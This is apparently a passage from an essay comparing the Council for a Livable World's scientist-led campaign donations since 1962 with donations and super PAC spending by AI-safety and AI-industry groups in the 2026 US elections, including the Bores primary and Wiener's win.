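Non-profit corporations may not forward donations to candidates, so the Council does this through a PAC, the Candidate Fund. The Council for Livable World Candidate Fund's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists gifts that supporters earmarked for particular House candidates that January, many of them between $10 and $150. The fund had about $24,000 of its own in the bank. According to ProPublica's *Council For A Livable World Candidate Fund*, it took in $49,070 over the 2024 cycle and spent nothing on independent campaigning. According to ProPublica's *Council For A Livable World Candidate Fund PRE-GENERAL Filings*, its receipts in the last reporting period before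 a general election fell from $138,439 in 2012 to $2,225 in 2024. Some of that fall may be because donors moved online, since supporters can now give to endorsed candidates through the website ActBlue.

### What "helped elect" means

The Council claims to have helped elect more than 400 members of Congress since 1962. It counts endorsed candidates who won, whether or not they needed its help.

Many of the 400 winners the Council backed plainly did not need its help. The Council looks for candidates who can win, which is sensible but makes a high success rate easy to achieve. It also supports many sitting members. According to the 1968 brochure, only six of its first 22 winners were challengers taking a seat for the first time. The Council's *Senate Victories* lists ten winners for 2014. Nine already held their seats, and only one of the ten, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, won by less than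 ten percentage points. If that year was typical, about 40 of the 400 were in races close enough for outside help to matter, and the Council's share of the money would have decided only a few of those. One year is a small sample, though, and Senate races were cheaper in the 1960s and 1970s, so the Council's money went further.

The Council's record looks better in other years. In 2018, 14 of the 15 Senate candidates it backed won, as did 25 of its 35 House candidates. It seems to have taken more risks in the House, where a smaller share of its candidates won. Three of its Senate winners in 2020 and one in 2022 took seats from the other party. All its Senate candidates won in 2026.

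Joe Biden was perhaps the Council's best investment after McGovern. The Council was among the first groups to endorse him for the Senate in 1972, when he was 29, and he won by about 3,000 votes. As with McGovern, many other things could account for such a small margin.

The Council's candidate could also lose to someone who went on to vote as the Council wanted. Richard Schweiker, a Republican, beat its candidate Joseph Clark in Pennsylvania in 1968. Five years later the Council listed Schweiker among the senators with distinguished records on its issues.

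Nearly all claims that the Council was influential come from the Council itself or people close to it. Even Lanouette, Szilard's biographer, is a former board member. The record supports the modest claim that the Council probably decided one Senate race and may have decided a few others.

### Access, votes and elections

Szilard thought that donations would get scientists a proper hearing. This is hard to test because people mostly give to politicians who already agree with them. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* therefore used a randomised experiment. A liberal group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. Everyone due to attend had given to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, about the donations. It told the other offices only that the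 attendees were constituents.

Only 2.4 per cent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when they expected ordinary constituents, compared with 12.5 per cent when they expected donors. Those percentages represent about three and eight offices, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The donors were not famous or especially rich, as Kalla and Broockman point out, and the offices didn't know whether they had given to that particular member.

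The experiment is good evidence for the first half of Szilard's theory, but seven in eight offices that expected donors didn't offer a meeting with the member or the chief of staff. The experiment also doesn't show why donors did better. ThinkProgress quotes the researchers as saying that officials may want to keep possible contributors happy, or may expect donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. The effect may not hold everywhere. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to American cities and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. But the law requires cities to answer such requests, while a congressman can choose whom to meet.

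*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, argues that access has little value in itself but lets a group try to shape a bill while members are drafting it. According to the study, legislators make time for people who bring them electoral support or useful information. Szilard planned to offer both.

Evidence that money changes votes is much weaker. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed about forty studies of PAC donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the results, donations had no significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's position. Donations could still affect less visible behavior, such as which questions a senator asks at a hearing.

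Money seems to have only a small effect on election results too. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House*, Steven Levitt (1994) compared races in which the same two candidates met more than once, to separate the effect of spending from the quality of the candidates. He estimated that an extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, won a candidate at most about a third of one per cent of the vote. South Dakota in 1962 had about as many voters as a House district, and on Levitt's estimate the Council's $20,000 could have accounted for McGovern's margin, but not for a margin of even one percentage point.

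### The treaties and New START

The Council for a Livable World's *Legislative Achievements* credits the Council and the members of Congress it helped elect with contributing to the ratification of seven arms control treaties. It also lists the American moratorium on nuclear tests, in force since 1992, and limits on the MX missile and the B-2 bomber. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent since the mid-1980s, though the end of the Cold War surely contributed more to this than any lobby did.

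New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited America and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The Council gave senators information during the ratification fight. The Senate approved the treaty that December by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two-thirds. Thirteen of the 71 were Republicans, and the treaty would have failed without them. By then most of the Council's money went to Democrats, nearly all of whom would have supported a Democratic president's treaty anyway. The Council called the result a victory for the Obama administration and for former security officials of both parties.

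Electing sympathetic senators could do little to keep the treaties in force. A president needs the Senate's consent to enter a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without it. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Both treaties were on the Council's list of achievements. New START could be extended only once, by up to five years, and Biden, whom the Council had first endorsed nearly half a century earlier, agreed to the extension with Russia in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The two governments negotiated no successor, so the Senate had nothing to vote on when the treaty expired in February 2026. New START was the last treaty limiting the world's two largest arsenals, and the Council issued a statement on its end. Four years earlier, the Council had celebrated its sixtieth anniversary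 by pointing to how far the world's arsenals had shrunk (Council for a Livable World, 2022).

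## 2025 and 2026: AI safety donors and the comparison with the Council

A month after the Council's sixtieth anniversary, people worried about advanced AI were discussing Szilard's earlier failure to influence decisions about the bomb. *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (Langosco, 2022) summarised a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on how Szilard and the physicist Niels Bohr failed. In 1944 Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed, but a month later Roosevelt and Churchill resolved to keep the project completely secret and to put Bohr under surveillance. Burja and Lerangis concluded that prestige, expertise, access and good arguments do not reliably affect decisions, and that "you must yourself be the decision-maker".

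Langosco accepted only a weaker version, that experts need to understand how the institutions around them make decisions. A commenter replied that Bohr and Szilard had far more influence than most scientists and failed because the task was very hard. Officials saw them as authorities on building the bomb and had no particular reason to defer to them on using it. The defeat of the May-Johnson bill also counts against the strong version, because scientists helped to bring it about without holding any office.

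Other writers on AI have drawn on the same period. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) looks to the bomb projects for insights for scientists developing transformative technologies. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* urges AI developers to demand limits, as the early nuclear experts did. Guerreschi leads a coalition seeking a US-China AI treaty inspired by the Baruch Plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) draws lessons for AI from the nuclear age.

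No AI safety group seems to have named the Council as its model, and the donors of 2025 and 2026 had more recent examples to react to. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and gives to candidates of both parties, said he did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had shaped most candidates' positions on crypto (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Many other donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money where it will do the most good. They probably arrived at a method like Szilard's because they had a similar problem, not because they had read about him.

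### The freeze as a rival model

Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, prefers the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s as a precedent. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, called on America and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She kept the demand simple because she thought the technical arguments in campaigns about single weapons kept most people away. That year activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. Reagan carried the districts, but 59 per cent of voters approved the freeze. In June 1982 about a million people marched for it in New York. Later ballot measures covered roughly a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. Catholic bishops, unions and retired admirals joined the movement.

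Szilard's 1961 list included objections to counterforce strategy and to the director of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and is hard to imagine on a ballot paper. He had turned from votes to money partly because he had too few supporters. A campaign with tens of millions of supporters would not have that problem.

The freeze's effect on policy is uncertain. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a review of past campaigns to restrain technologies, gives rough estimates of protesters' influence: 20 to 40 per cent on Reagan's move towards arms control, and 5 to 15 per cent on the treaties that followed. Reagan's administration rejected the freeze itself. Scientists also worked alongside the movement. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran argue that significant changes in global policy generally take long struggles by coalitions of advocates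 and key players. On that view, the Council and the freeze complemented each other.

The idea has spread quickly. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on 20 October 2026, with partners including the Women's March and a nurses' union. By December the approach was prominent enough for a conservative magazine to attack it. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) described its supporters as the most dogmatic opponents of AI. Some people worried about AI also oppose the approach. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that safety advocates would be "summoning spirits" they cannot control.

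Leicht's worry is reasonable, because the public and safety advocates do not always have the same complaints about AI. In November 2026 voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but someone can oppose a data centre over electricity bills and have no view on whether AI might escape human control. Insiders working on AI policy have also had more success than Szilard had by 1961. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the British government's AI Security Institute, though Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

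### Donations from AI companies' employees

Donations made directly to a candidate's campaign, known as hard money, are the closest parallel to the Council's method. On LessWrong, an online forum popular with people worried about AI, users in several public threads urged readers to donate to candidates including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Both were state legislators running for the US House of Representatives. Bores was the main author of the RAISE Act, a New York law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the leading AI companies. Wiener had written a stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and then SB 53, which became law.

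According to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. That averages over $12,500 for each employee who gave, so only about 70 people were involved. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. (Transformer's own main donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety groups.)

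Bores had received $186,000 of this money and Wiener more than $110,000. The Council's $20,000 for McGovern in 1962 would be worth roughly $215,000 in 2026, which is close to what Bores received. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, analysed later filings up to June and found larger sums.

| Candidate | Donors | Given to the campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGovern, 1962 | Council supporters | $20,000 (about $215,000 in 2026 prices) | Won by 597 votes |
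| Bores, to June 2026 | 45 Anthropic employees | $254,000 | Lost the primary |
| Bores, to June 2026 | 16 OpenAI employees | $86,000 | Lost the primary |
| Wiener, to June 2026 | 34 Anthropic employees | About $200,000 | Won |
| Wiener, to June 2026 | 17 OpenAI employees | $93,000 | Won |

The Council's supporters each gave candidates about $30 in 1968, or about $300 in today's money. The Anthropic employees who gave to Bores averaged about $5,600. A few dozen well-paid people can therefore give as much as thousands of donors once did, but they soon reach the legal cap, after which the total can grow only if more people give.

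Hard money is worth more per dollar than money a super PAC spends. A campaign can use it to hire staff or put out the message the candidate wants, while a super PAC has to guess what that message is. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for campaigns and super PACs and now runs an AI safety group, told Transformer that candidates want their campaigns fully funded first and outside help second.

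The forum threads did roughly what the Council's letters to supporters did, but no board of scientists decided what to ask for. The donors also don't seem to have bundled their gifts. A campaign has to report the employers of its larger donors, so Bores could see that 45 of those donors worked at Anthropic, but he would have had to infer what they wanted.

### The super PACs and the Bores primary

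The employees' gifts were small compared with what super PACs spent. The first big AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its approach resembled that of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), Fairshake built up a huge fund, punished candidates who opposed its preferred rules and gave money to allies in both parties.

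Public First launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helps lead it. It has one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and a third for candidates of either party, and a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million, and five of his employees together gave it $2.2 million.

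Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, the money was for educating the public about AI policy, and the company barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. Many newspapers had assumed it would pay for election advertising. Anthropic disclosed the limit only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political donations by government contractors. The gift could still support election work indirectly, because a 501(c)(4) generally has to keep such work below half of its spending. Spending Anthropic's money on education would therefore let the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

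A third group, Guardrails Alliance, draws on tech workers and teachers' unions and had raised $11.7 million by October. It mostly opposes candidates. Its affiliate Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Szilard had joked about threatening to withhold donations, but the Council never threatened to campaign against anyone who disagreed with it. According to Curi, safety groups and individual donors had spent a total of $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. This excludes the industry's spending.

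Much of the money went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan, on 23 June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that safety super PACs spent $19 million for him, about 75 times what Anthropic's employees had given his campaign. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman whom former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed with $10 million. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores and told both sides he would not take direction from either.

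Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in an article on the website of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, gave a similar account in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He said that Bores had polled in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash then took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may have been real, but the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf would also explain much of his rise.

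Carson meant that the campaign had made other politicians less afraid. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these super PACs are partly sending a signal, either that the industry will go after politicians who regulate without it or that safety donors will stand by those who do. If the Manhattan race convinced other legislators that safety donors would stand by them, the money achieved something even though Bores lost. That is hard to check, and Public First had an interest in claiming it. As for the seat itself, $19 million could at most have decided which of two Democrats won it, and both favoured regulation.

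### The November results

In the spring, Transformer suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger". By 6 November, though, safety super PACs and their allies had spent $44.4 million on the elections and industry super PACs $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Gage counts Guardrails Alliance among the allies and describes it as a populist group that cares more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

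Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Of the three, its super PACs spent the most in South Carolina, where they put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's wins were in safe seats, and such wins are as weak a sign of influence as the Council's tally of 400 winners.

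The Democrats Public First supported won, including candidates in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania, while most of the Republicans it supported lost. All five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a network that picked candidates by party alone would have had much the same record. The party's gains can't explain one of the Guardrails results, the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, but many things could have decided a single race.

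Wiener won the San Francisco seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up, beating Connie Chan, a member of the city's governing board whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Zhou and Gilman (*Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, 2026) found at least $18 million of spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan. Gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI employees came to less than 2 per cent of the $18 million, so he would very probably have won without them. Still, safety donors now have a congressman who has written AI law and knows they supported him early.

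### How well the comparison holds

Szilard's plan depended on the Senate's power over treaties. An AI law also has to pass the House and get the president's signature, and a few friendly senators can do little about either. Leading the Future points out that such a law will in practice need 60 votes in the Senate. That is fewer than the two-thirds a treaty needs, and the same rule lets 41 senators block a bill. Safety donors may need to block one, because Leading the Future wants a federal law to override state laws, and New York and California already have laws worth defending. If donors mainly want to stop a bill, as the scientists did in 1945, senators from small states are as useful to them as Szilard thought.

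The donors, however, chose seats in Manhattan and San Francisco, where campaigning is expensive and a Democrat was certain to win. In 1962 the Council's money helped to take a seat from a Republican. According to Sledge, only 5 per cent of what Leading the Future and Public First had spent by late October went to contested general-election races.

Backing Bores and Wiener is still defensible. The donors were choosing people, and a House member who can draft an AI bill and explain it to colleagues may be worth much more than one vote in 435. This is also close to what Burja and Lerangis recommended, since it puts someone who understands the problem among the decision-makers. The argument is stronger for backing Wiener, who won, than for spending a further $19 million on Bores.

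Cheap Senate seats have also become hard to find. A small-state campaign in the 1960s cost around $300,000, or about $3 million today. In 2026 Fairshake alone spent almost $13.5 million on the Senate race in Nebraska, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026). Donors may now get more for their money in state legislatures. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won his state Senate race in June after months of publicly defying opposition to his AI safety work. State legislators can pass AI laws, but they had no power to limit nuclear weapons in Szilard's day.

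The Council's early candidates faced hostile newspaper columns, but not a $100 million fund set up to defeat people like them. Eliosoff told Curi that he started giving because he feared politicians would stay silent about AI if a rich and ruthless group might target them. So far the threat has worked less well than he feared, partly because the industry is so unpopular that its support can hurt a candidate. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, in part because OpenAI's staff objected. But Leading the Future ended the elections with more than $20 million and promises to return in 2028.

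Many of the donors work for AI companies and own shares that could make them extremely rich if those companies succeed. This makes the comparison with the Council more awkward, because the scientists who advised it had no ownership stake in the missile programme. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation protects established companies from newer ones, which would make Anthropic's support for regulation self-serving.

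However, rules strict enough to slow AI development would cost these donors money. OpenAI's employees gave to Bores while their president was paying for attacks on him, and one engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000 to Public First. Most of them are probably sincere, but a sincere person can still prefer the rules that her own company would find easiest to follow, and a senator who meets her can't easily tell whether she is an independent expert or a company's advocate. Senators could more easily recognize the Council's scientists as independent experts, which was central to Szilard's plan.

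Secrecy adds to the difficulty. In the spring, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors. Leading the Future named all its super PAC's donors, although it also funds a non-profit that doesn't name its own. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave Public First $500,000, said the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". It is, but it is a strange choice for a group that asks AI companies to be more transparent. It also gives up an advantage of the Council's method, in which senators knew who had sent the money. Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires, much as Alexander had accused the Council's senators in 1964, and hidden donors make such a charge harder to answer.

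Donors who give openly also risk hurting their chances of working in government. Public, searchable federal records list the name and employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200. If an AI researcher gives to Bores and later wants a post in a Republican administration, officials there could hold the gift against her. This worry is plausible, since Trump's allies have already attacked Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism. A Council supporter who taught chemistry in Ohio faced little of this risk. But AI safety has few experts, and the people most willing to give $7,000 to a candidate are often the ones a government would need to hire to write and enforce the rules.
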